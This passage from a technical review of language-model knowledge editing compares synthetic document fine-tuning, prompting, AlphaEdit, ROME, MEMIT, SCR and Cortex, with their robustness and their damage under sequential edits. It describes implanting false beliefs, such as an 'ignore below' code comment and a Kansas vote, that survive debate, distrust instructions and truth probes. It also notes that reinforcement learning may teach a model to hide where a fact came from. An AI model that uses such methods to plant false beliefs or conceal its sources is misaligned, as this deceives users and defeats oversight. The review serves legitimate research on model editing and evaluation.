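| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing in the training data |

Facts from after the training cutoff are the least informative about robustness, because the model has no original answer to revert to and often favoured the false version even before editing. The team had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so a story in which the event never happened looked more likely than the truth. One entry in the published list, on attacks against Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, describes a real event, so it is unclear what was false about that story.

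The claims graded egregious vary in plausibility. They include the absurd claims that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places and that the Berlin Wall was an intelligence hoax. They also include two that are wrong but not absurd: that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and that programmers widely use a comment reading "ignore below". Some later tests use only these two to represent the whole grade.

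### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Synthetic document fine-tuning is ordinary fine-tuning on a large, varied set of invented texts. It has five steps:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. For Kansas, it gives the margin (52 to 48 percent), the high turnout in rural counties, and the six-week abortion ban that followed.
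2. A language model lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then ideas for each kind.
3. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers put a fixed tag at the start of each document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They train a LoRA adapter of rank 64 to predict the next token throughout this mixture, except in the tag itself.

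The tag and the web pages are meant to keep the implanted fact out of unrelated answers, where the model otherwise tends to mention it. In one of the team's examples, a model with a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentions the drug when a user asks about careers in healthcare policy. The model learns to write about the fact mainly after the tag, which never appears in ordinary conversations. This reduced stray mentions considerably, although they remained somewhat more common than in the unedited model.

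The new answers usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For egregious facts, adding more documents beyond that range kept helping. Documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the fact plainly. Making them more realistic helped much less, and replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference.

Even when every document opened with a warning that someone had inserted the document to make the model believe something false, only the egregious facts became weaker. When the researchers instead trained the model on chats in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the story was true, the model gave its original answers once they removed that prompt.

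### Why varied documents work better than paraphrases

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of training texts at 40,000 and generating them from 1, 10, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 different prompts. With a single prompt, all the texts were paraphrases of the original description. More variety greatly increased how often the model used the fact in practical tasks, causal questions and estimates, but hardly affected its answers to direct questions.

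A likely reason is that paraphrases always present the fact in the same context. A model trained on 40,000 versions of one text about baking can predict them by linking 450°F to the names and arguments in that text. A recipe, an oven manual and a bakery's insurance form share little except the temperature, so a model trained on such varied documents predicts them better if it links 450°F to cakes in general. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix context reliance with paraphrases and failed, which fits this explanation.

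The ablation does not rule out the simpler explanation that a more varied set of documents covers more of the fact's consequences, including some close to the test questions. A manual on bakery safety, for example, would almost directly teach the answer to a question about bakery safety. PropMEND's results showed how much training on consequences can matter. If so, broader coverage would still help anyone making an edit, but the model would have to see most kinds of use in training before it handled them well.

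### Using the fact when nobody asks for it

Three tests measure whether the model applies an implanted fact. For the cake story, they include requests like these:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal question | What temperature-related safety rules should a commercial bakery follow? |
| Estimate | How much should bakeries budget for maintaining their equipment? |

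The system prompt and document training both made the model use the false fact often in all three tests, although much less often for egregious facts in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. The document-trained models gave the implanted answer as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, though all their synthetic documents were in English.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false story or the truth, and looked for specific details. An answer that cites the fact can therefore count as using it even if the fact barely affects the result. One false story holds that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by Fibonacci ratios. When asked for the yearly tuition revenue of university programmes combining psychology and finance, the prompted model cited this effect and estimated $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit estimated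 $23.4 million without mentioning the effect, and the document-trained model estimated $66 million. Each estimate comes from a single response.

### Three challenges

The first challenge was a system prompt telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find what was false in a text that stated the implanted fact. The last was a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and tried to change the model's answer.

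The instruction to distrust its training only slightly reduced how often the document-trained model gave the new answer. The prompted model reverted much more often, and AlphaEdit's edits also failed under pressure. In the debates, prompted models often abandoned the fact, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. The published transcripts for the Kansas story illustrate the difference:

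| Challenge | Prompted model | Document-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust your training | Says voters rejected the amendment | Says it passed, 52 to 48 percent |
| Find the falsehood | Identifies the result as false and says 59 percent voted against | Quibbles over the six-week ban and repeats that the amendment passed |
| Debate | Still says it passed at first, then calls its own account "problematic" | Concedes that the picture is complex but keeps the result |

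The distrust instruction puts the prompted model at a particular disadvantage. That model was not fine-tuned, so the system prompt was the only thing it had been "taught", and the instruction in effect told it to ignore the edit. The critique and the debate are fairer comparisons, and document training did better in both.

Egregious facts were the main exception. The model with the false law of gravity used an inverse-cube law when solving physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text about it. When the team showed models the complete true and false accounts side by side, neither prompting nor document training often made them choose the false account of an egregious fact.

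The scoring leaves out ambiguous answers, so it could understate how much a challenge weakens an edit. Suppose that after a debate, 30 of 100 answers support the new fact, 10 support the original and 60 are ambiguous. The published rate would be 75 percent, even though only 30 percent of all the answers clearly supported the new fact.

### Arguments, distractors and evidence

The debates mostly tested resistance to argument. In the Kansas transcripts, the opponent asks how such a narrow win could trigger a ban immediately, but never says outright that voters rejected the amendment. Slocum and colleagues separately tested the effect of evidence by giving the model a simulated web search that returned the true account. This substantially reduced the document-trained model's use of the false fact, and the account was more effective as a search result than in a system prompt or a user's message.

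The unedited model was about as easy to sway in the opposite direction. When the search returned the false account, the model adopted it for most types of fact, despite having learned the truth in training. The loss of the implanted fact therefore mainly reflects a general tendency to follow authoritative text. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit edits mostly failed after the model was given a passage supporting the original answer. For an agent that searches the web, such evidence is probably a greater threat to an edit than an insistent user.

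When the team surrounded questions with 2, 3, 5 or 10 distractors (unrelated but provocative clauses), the document-trained models still gave the new answer as often as before.

The team also checked whether the document-trained model was only playing along. An unedited model told to pretend that the false fact was true did well on direct questions but often dropped the pretence when told to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also used subtle false facts and those from before the cutoff less often than the document-trained model did. These results make simple role-play a less likely explanation, though *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) maintains that role-play and dependence on context remain concerns with document-trained beliefs.

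### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning might help a model detect that an implanted fact is false. The team tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six facts: two egregious, two subtle and two from before the cutoff. They prompted it to think critically, question the reliability of its knowledge and look for contradictions. They varied the length of its reasoning by asking for 0 to 30 steps, for deeper analysis, or for anything from five seconds to a working day of thought, and by enforcing an exact number of tokens.

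None of these consistently reduced how often the model gave the new answer. The model switched between the false and the true account in at most 10 percent of its reasoning traces. In one trace on the cake story, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. When it switched, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious false facts and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

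The test covers reasoning only up to 1,200 tokens, because the model began to repeat itself beyond that. Its two egregious facts were the oven temperature and the "ignore below" comment, neither of which leads to an obvious contradiction. A model given a false law of gravity, by contrast, could derive planetary orbits from it and find that they do not match the real ones. The result is therefore better evidence about believable falsehoods than about absurd ones.

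### How far plausibility predicts success

Slocum and colleagues measured each fact's plausibility to the unedited model in two ways. They asked the model to rate the fact's plausibility from 1 to 10, and they recorded the log probability it gave the false option in multiple-choice questions. The next table shows how each measure correlated with the success of document training across the 24 facts.

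| Test after training | Model's rating | Log probability of the false option |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Multiple choice | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Choice between full accounts | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Told to distrust its training | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Find the falsehood | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The paper says the second measure reaches r² values near 0.6, but the plots label these values as r. If the labels are right, the log probability explains only about 15 to 41 percent of the variation. Plausibility matters, but it leaves much of the difference between facts unexplained.

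The model's own rating of a new fact predicts fairly well whether it will defend the fact against criticism, but poorly whether it will repeat it. Training can apparently make a model state almost anything when asked directly. When the claim is criticized, the model also draws on whatever else it has learned about the subject, and nearly all of that contradicts an absurd claim. Most real updates, such as a new office-holder, should be among the easier facts for a model to defend.

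### What the probes add

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to distinguish true statements from false. Standard probes classified most facts from both prompting and document training as true. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained partly on implanted facts detected most of the false ones, but missed all five from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Models abandoned prompted facts when challenged even though those facts had passed the standard probe, so passing it is weak evidence of robustness.

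### How fair the comparison is

AlphaEdit was the hardest of the three methods to apply because it changes one object for a given subject and relation. The team had to break each story into single-sentence claims and rewrite every claim in that form. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, but a longer one adds words before the subject, which alters the key that AlphaEdit uses. Generating more rewrites of each claim did not reliably help.

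Many claims in the Kansas story also share one subject, the amendment, and closed-form editors handle multiple edits to the same subject badly. The appendix describes an update to the up-projection matrix, the first of the two feed-forward matrices, whereas AlphaEdit normally changes the second. If that description is accurate, the experiment tested a different editor. Either way, the failure here is weak evidence about AlphaEdit's ability to change a single triple.

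The team, by contrast, tuned the prompt for each fact. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts per fact, and the team used the one that most often made the model choose the false account over the true one. Pasting in the full description worked less well, as did adding 20 example exchanges. A better-written prompt is therefore unlikely to close the gap, although the team didn't select prompts for their resistance to challenges.

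Document training had an advantage because the team developed its recipe on the same Llama model. On Gemma and on Qwen 3 without reasoning, success in some tests was about 20 percent lower. Results on models from 1 to 72 billion parameters stayed level or improved with size.

It is also by far the most expensive of the three. Writing 20 million tokens of documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, not counting the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter model. For plausible facts, 2,000 documents repeated many times worked about as well. Using that few would reduce the writing cost to roughly $4 but would not reduce the training cost. For the "ignore below" comment, using the smaller set lowered success on open questions from 80 to 50 percent.

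Implanting a fact well does not seem to require a large weight change. LoRA adapters of rank 1, the rank of a single ROME edit, also implanted facts well when trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one. These adapters change many matrices, while a ROME edit changes only one, but the result suggests that the variety and amount of training text matter more than the size of the update.

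### Later work with the same recipe

Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to use what they learn this way. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, mainly with the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The models often recalled a fact when asked directly but ignored it in the tasks the researchers had implanted it for. The researchers dropped the tag, sometimes left out the web pages, and wrote documents closer to the task. For instance, a document would say what European regulators require when someone rewrites a particular kind of software, rather than state that those regulators prefer defensive programming.

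These changes make the models use the fact more but protect unrelated answers less. Training also made the larger gpt-oss model end 2 to 10 percent of its responses with gibberish and lowered the models' scores on general benchmarks.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also found limited generalisation. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of models' answers to closely related questions, but not their behaviour on downstream tasks. These topics involve opinions as well as facts, so the result does not directly contradict the findings about cakes and concrete. But it suggests that Slocum and colleagues' success in practical tasks may not extend to every kind of belief.

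The most direct follow-up tries to make in-context edits as robust as edits made by training on documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then used that part of the prompt for a fact the model had never seen. If the method works, one training run is enough for any number of later edits.

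A response counts as a success only if the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 percent for the unedited model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. On causal questions and estimates, the method did nearly as well as separate document training for each fact, except for facts from after the cutoff. The unedited model scored low partly because it often used the fact but said where it came from, which would not be a fault in an ordinary update.

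The methods still differed when the model was challenged. Sutradhar and Roger asked about each fact, then told the model that reliable sources contradicted its answer, and then that authoritative references stated the opposite. The specially trained model kept the fact more often than a model that was only prompted, but less often than a model trained on documents about that fact alone. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. Its reward penalised any mention of the prompt, so it may partly have taught the model to hide that the fact came from the prompt.

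Separate document training, in which each model is trained on documents about a single false fact, made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, a harm that the challenges do not reveal. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models about real entities, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names they had made up. The model trained to use facts from its prompt kept most of its ability to tell these apart. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed for either method, so those benchmarks would not have shown the harm.

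## What remains of each method after many successive edits

Keeping a model up to date takes a long series of edits, and each new edit can damage the earlier ones and the rest of the model. The damage researchers measure depends partly on how strictly they score an edit.

### Why strict scoring lowers the results

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and tested edited models on questions they had got wrong before editing. The drop they report, from about 96 to 38.5 percent, comes from four changes to the test made together. They put a task instruction before the question, replaced teacher forcing with free generation, had another language model judge the answer, and let the edited model write until it stopped instead of cutting its answer at the length of the correct one. The table shows the percentage success on the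 exact wording of the edit as these changes are added one by one, for 3,000 questions on Llama 3 8B.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With a task instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| And free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| And a judge model | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
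| And natural stopping | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Free generation lowered the scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by between 8 and 14 points, WISE's by 25 and GRACE's by 38. Natural stopping caused a larger drop for every method except GRACE, whose score was already near zero. The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes, though. Without the task instruction, free generation did not lower FT-M's score, and natural stopping then lowered it from 100 to 20.2 percent.

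Many of these models produce the new answer but then fail to stop. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. The strict score counts this as a failure, the same as reverting to the original answer, so it understates how often the models can produce the new fact.

GRACE lost most of its score because of the task instruction, which evidently changed the activation GRACE uses to look up edits. On the full Llama 3 test, GRACE scored 1.8 percent on the exact wording but 10.3 percent on paraphrases. The paraphrase score is higher probably because the original model answered some paraphrases correctly when GRACE found no match, while the test includes only questions whose exact wording that model got wrong.

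### A thousand edits, one at a time

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 successive edits to each model and applied the strict scoring. The first three columns show success on the exact wording, and the last shows how well Llama 3 preserved its answers to unrelated questions.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Locality, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 | 45.4 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
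| WISE | 19.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

FT-M kept far more edits than any other method, but on Llama 3 it ruined nearly every unrelated answer. GRACE left all of those answers intact but made almost no successful edits. The average success rate of the methods other than FT-M is about 3 percent. The paper gives it as 9.3 percent, but that figure includes FT-M.

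MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, and FT-M did best when it made them one at a time, but neither reached 30 percent on Llama 3 in the batch experiments. MEMIT was also given five batches of 20 edits, and every batch was retested after each step. Success on the first batch started high and fell sharply as later batches were added, and the later batches were less successful from the start. Sequential editing therefore overwrites old edits and also makes the model harder to edit.

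### Weight editors against a store of text

Yang and colleagues left out methods that supply the new fact as text, but Ren and colleagues included one, SCR, which looks up the fact and puts it in the prompt. They also let the models generate answers freely and used a judge model to grade them. The judge agreed with human raters in 96 percent of 250 cases. The table shows zsRE results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The sequential run seems to have covered 100 facts.

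| Method | Single edit: exact wording | Single edit: paraphrase | Sequential: exact wording | Sequential: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ROME | 36 | 42 | 1 | 0 |
| MEND | 36 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 24 | 46 | 35 |
| WISE | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GRACE | 31 | 3 | 38 | 3 |
| SCR | 85 | 84 | 90 | 90 |

ROME and MEND were the best weight editors on paraphrases after a single edit, but both fell to zero after many. AlphaEdit improved from 24 to 35 percent, and its paraphrase score on Llama 3.1 also rose over the first few hundred edits. Ren and colleagues do not explain these gains. Repeated edits may teach the model to give a short answer directly, which would help with every question in this format.

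Even single edits did badly on the reasoning model, partly because it had time to reject them as it reasoned. One edit changed the father of Eteocles, a son of Oedipus in Greek legend, to the Frankish king Dagobert. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", rejected that answer, and settled on Clovis I, another Frankish king. The edit had moved the answer away from Greek legend, but not to the intended name. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not consistently weaken facts implanted with thousands of documents.

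On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the methods failed after very different numbers of edits. This table shows success on paraphrases after a given number of zsRE edits, where "all" means the full test set of more than 1,000.

| Edits | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 63 | 51 | 61 | 86 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 60 | not reported |
| 500 | 0 | 2 | 58 | 67 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 77 |
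| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 76 |

MEMIT scored 58 percent after 500 edits, with no sign of decline, but zero after 1,000, so a test with a few hundred edits can be misleading.

He, Song and Sun, who developed SCR, also wrote this comparison with two others. It describes SCR as a reference baseline, not a direct competitor. The choice of rivals also favours SCR, because the fine-tuning methods include FT-L, the weak variant, and AdaLoRA, but not FT-M, which kept the most edits in Yang and colleagues' test. The size of SCR's lead is less certain than the general result, which is still credible because Huang and colleagues, a separate team, also found that a fact in the prompt carried over to other forms of a question better than any weight edit did.

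### What "locality" measures here

Ren and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers as the original model did. By that definition, the unedited model must score 100 percent, but the unedited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores 15.5 percent. According to the appendix, the judge compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer, so 15.5 percent is the unedited model's accuracy on those questions. A method can keep that score while changing most of the model's answers, as long as it replaces wrong answers with other wrong answers.

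A supplementary table applies the stated formula and counts only answers that match the original model's word for word.

| Method | Single edit | Sequential edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SCR | 64.7 | 46.0 |
| WISE | 51.8 | 67.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| ROME | 2.8 | 0.0 |

SCR appears more harmful here than in the main results, where its locality roughly equals the unedited model's. After sequential editing, it changed more than half of the unrelated answers. Some of these changes are probably only in wording, which this strict count includes. But SCR is supposed to leave the prompt unchanged when no stored fact is relevant, so the answer should be identical. The language model that checks relevance must therefore often mark irrelevant facts as relevant.

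### What SCR costs

With 1,000 stored facts, SCR took 1.75 seconds to answer a question, while a model edited with AlphaEdit took 0.83 seconds. Each AlphaEdit edit took about 14 seconds, whereas adding a fact to SCR's store took practically no time. At these rates, SCR takes less total time until users have asked about 15 questions per stored fact (14.07 / 0.92). This count includes all questions, because SCR searches the store every time.

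Increasing the store from 100 to 1,000 facts raised the time per answer only from 1.67 to 1.75 seconds and did not change memory use. Accuracy fell more, although Ren and colleagues describe it as equally stable. When SCR retrieved three statements per question, the larger store lowered success from 95 to 86 percent on the exact wording and from 87 to 80 percent on paraphrases. With only one retrieved statement, paraphrase success fell from 78 to 69 percent. A thousand facts is a small store, and accuracy might fall further in a larger one.

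The team also tried SCR on top of edited models. After the full set of edits, SCR scored 46.4 percent on portability with an unedited model, but 26.8 percent with a model that had also received the same facts through AlphaEdit. After 100 edits with ROME, every score was zero even with retrieval, because the model could no longer use the retrieved text. After 500 edits, MEMIT alone still succeeded on 71 percent of exact wordings, but MEMIT with SCR succeeded on none. The two figures may come from different runs, or the model may have lost the ability to process a longer prompt before it lost the ability to answer the edited question.

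### Small changes in weak directions

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why weight editing damages models. Over ordinary text, a layer's output varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They recorded outputs for n = 100,000 prompts and used singular value decomposition to find these directions. Each direction has a singular value σ, and the output's typical size along it is σ/√n. If an edit moves the output by c along that direction, the relative change is

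R = √n |c| / σ.

In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, σ ranges from 0.00000338 in the weakest direction to 194.1 in the strongest. Suppose an edit moves the output by 0.001 along each of these two directions. That is about 0.2 percent of the output's typical size in the strongest direction, but about 94,000 times its typical size in the weakest. Later layers receive the distorted output and may pass the distortion on. If successive edits push in the same direction, R grows in proportion to their number.

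The argument assumes that some directions are very weak, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay fixed as edits accumulate. Measurements by Ren and colleagues support the first assumption well, but the third fails quickly. They accept this and argue that the actual damage is then worse than their formula predicts.

A larger limitation is that the theorem concerns only relative size. Dividing by a very small σ gives a large R whether or not later layers use that direction, and the paper explicitly does not assume that weak directions carry meaning. Some may contain little more than rounding error, since the largest σ in layer 5 is more than 50 million times the smallest.

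The measurements also have problems. After one AlphaEdit edit, the average R across the 4,096 directions of layer 5 was 339, but a single direction with an R of 1.38 million accounts for about 337 of that average. The reported average change in the output is also identical, to two decimal places, for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit at layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. These methods change the weights differently, so the measurement may reflect something other than the edits.

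Larger values of R were associated with worse results for some editors. The rank correlation between R and success on the exact wording was −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME, and only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. But R and damage both tend to increase with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

The strong directions are more informative. The team measured how closely the ten strongest directions in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 matched those of the original model, where 1 is perfect agreement. With ROME, the match was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while success on paraphrases fell from 63 to 39 to 2 percent. With AlphaEdit, the match was still 0.96 after the full set of edits. This suggests that ROME's collapse involves the main structure of the model's representations, whatever happens in the weak directions. Ren and colleagues present their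 theory as a hypothesis that further work could refute, and do not reject weight editing altogether.

### Cortex: training on what the fact would change

The collapse of ROME and MEND does not mean that every weight editor must fail in sequence. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, made 50 zsRE edits one after another to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They measured how much of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt remained after they removed it:

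consolidation rate = (score after the edit − original score) / (score with the fact in the prompt − original score).

For example, a model that scores 10 percent originally, 90 percent with the fact in its prompt and 70 percent after the edit has a consolidation rate of 75 percent. A second measure, the retention rate, is the edited model's score on other questions and general tests divided by its original score on them.

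For each edit, Cortex has the model write questions for which the new fact might matter, then answer them with the fact in its context. It then trains the model to give the same answers without the fact in context, and to match the internal states it had with it. The training changes only a small set of new weights in the feed-forward layers. The Structural version adds channels to these layers, and the Synaptic version adds low-rank updates like LoRA's. Cortex also stores the questions from earlier edits and retrains on them, using the answers the model gives just before the new edit.

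After 50 edits, the Structural version consolidated 88.9 percent of the gain and retained 99.8 percent of the model's other performance. The Synaptic version consolidated 80.6 percent and retained 97.2 percent. AlphaEdit retained 96.0 percent but consolidated only 22.7 percent. ROME had the best consolidation rate of the older methods, at 28.5 percent.

Cortex has to retrain on old questions to retain earlier edits. When it did, its Structural and Synaptic versions both kept more than 96 percent accuracy on early edits and their paraphrases after 25 further edits. Accuracy fell to 40.5 percent for Structural and 8.0 percent for Synaptic without this retraining. Cortex never changes the weights it added for earlier facts, but the new weights affect the same computation and can override them.

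Much of the gap between Cortex and the older editors may arise because models edited with the older methods often fail to stop generating text. Between 86 and 91 percent of answers from models edited with FT-M, ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit ended in repetition or reached the 512-token limit, compared with less than 1 percent for Cortex. The consolidation rate combines results on the exact wording, paraphrases and portability, so it does not directly measure robustness to rewording. The Structural version scored 95.3 percent on the exact wording but 49.4 percent on portability.

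These are the developers' own results, and 50 edits is a short sequence. MEMIT appeared to work well on Llama 3.1 even after 500. A rate below 100 percent means that the edited model did worse than one with the fact in its prompt.

### Edited models that also read documents

Anand tested whether editing 1,000 facts changes how a model treats documents about other facts. The test measures the margin, which is the log probability of the answer in a passage minus that of the answer the model remembers. A positive margin means the model prefers the passage's answer, and the preference is stronger the further the margin is from zero in either direction. If the model gives the passage's answer a probability of 0.60 and its remembered answer 0.10, the margin is ln(0.60/0.10), or about 1.8, and the model follows the passage. If edits to unrelated facts change these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.40,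 the margin becomes about −0.7 and the model keeps its own answer.

A model that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its strongest preferences are usually right, since a system could use only those answers. The risk-coverage measure tests whether they are. It ranks the model's decisions from the largest margin to the smallest, ignoring sign, and calculates the error rate for the top decision, the top two and so on. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. In the example below, the model gets three of four questions right both before and after editing, but its one mistake moves from third place to first.

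| Decisions used | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident one | 0% | 100% |
| Top two | 0% | 50% |
| Top three | 33% | 33% |
| All four | 25% | 25% |
| Area | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Accuracy is 75 percent in both cases, but after editing, the model's confidence is no guide to when it is right.

Anand tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 174 facts that it had known reliably before editing and that shared no subject with the edits. Anand also checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. For comparison, Anand perturbed the weights with random noise matched in size to an edit. The last column shows how much the area rose after 1,000 edits.

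| Change to the model | MMLU | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 0 |
| Matched noise | 62.50% | 0.005 |
| Gently tuned LoRA | 62.75% | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 0.164 |

The gentle LoRA did not change the MMLU score but raised the area about 20 times as much as the noise did. The error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent.

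The paper's title says that this happens without a loss of accuracy, which is true on MMLU but not on every measure. The LoRA model's perplexity, its average uncertainty about the next word of ordinary text, rose from 9.8 to 29.0. Noise severe enough to raise perplexity to 26.0 increased the area by 0.088, not far below LoRA's 0.107, so general damage could explain much of the LoRA result. MEMIT is stronger evidence that editing has a specific effect, because it increased the area by more than this noise did while raising perplexity only to 11.5.

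The test also distinguishes good evidence from bad in an artificial way. Its "genuine updates" and false claims give the same answer about the same fact, so the model can only use the surrounding wording to decide which to trust. A drop in the score could therefore mean that the model has become less sensitive to phrasing, which is a narrower problem than losing the ability to judge evidence.

Both LoRA and MEMIT also lowered accuracy in the retrieval test with conflicting documents described earlier. Across the five models Anand compared there, a larger rise in the area was associated with lower accuracy. For individual questions, the margin after editing helped predict which answers would be wrong with LoRA, but not with MEMIT. On Mistral, the rise in area ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order of the same 1,000 LoRA edits, so its size there is uncertain.

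The damage from MEMIT is also hard to trace to a single layer. Applying its change to any one of the five edited layers barely affected the spread of the margins, but applying it to all five reduced the spread by 38 percent. Removing the change from any one layer undid only about half of that reduction.

### Why AlphaEdit is stable in one study and collapses in the other

AlphaEdit kept working in Ren and colleagues' sequential tests, but in Anand's main run it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score to 27.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The two studies agree at 100 edits. Anand's AlphaEdit models then scored between 61.75 and 63.25 percent on MMLU, almost the same as before editing, and in Ren and colleagues' tests DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average on mathematics tests fell only from 53.5 to 53.1 percent. The studies disagree only near 1,000 edits, where they used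 different models.

How well an editor holds up depends heavily on the model. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEdit held up best on Llama 3.1. On Llama-2-13B, its success on the exact wording fell from 37.7 percent after single edits to 28.1 percent after sequential editing. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, sequential editing reduced its success to zero or nearly zero at both settings they tried. MEMIT's effects also varied by model. In Anand's tests, it left Qwen2.5-7B with 60.5 percent on MMLU but reduced Mistral to 24.25 percent.

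Results also depend on the settings. On Llama 3.1, increasing the strength of one penalty on AlphaEdit's weight changes, from 1 to 10, raised its success after all the zsRE edits from 37.2 to 66.7 percent. The same change raised it from 0 to 19.8 percent on a counterfactual Wikidata set. Anand used the published settings but estimated the statistics of ordinary text from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. AlphaEdit uses these statistics to identify which directions it can change safely, so the smaller sample may have weakened its protection of other facts.

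AlphaEdit's results also depend partly on chance. When Anand made the same 1,000 edits in three different orders, the MMLU score was 27.5, 24.5 or 51.75 percent. It was 57.5 percent in a further run, apparently with batches of 200 edits, and 22.75 percent in another, apparently with batches of 50. In a single run of this length, AlphaEdit can therefore appear either to damage the model's abilities or to destroy them.

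Edit success stayed at 100 percent throughout Anand's collapsed runs. That score probably requires only that the new answer be more likely than the original, which can hold even when the model writes nonsense. Ren and colleagues required the model to write the answer, so AlphaEdit's 69 percent on Llama 3.1 after the full set shows that the model could still produce short answers. But they tested general abilities only after 10 and 100 edits, and on a different model, whose accuracy on unrelated questions had already fallen from 14.3 to 8.4 percent. AlphaEdit may therefore have done more harm to Llama 3.1 than its edit scores suggest.
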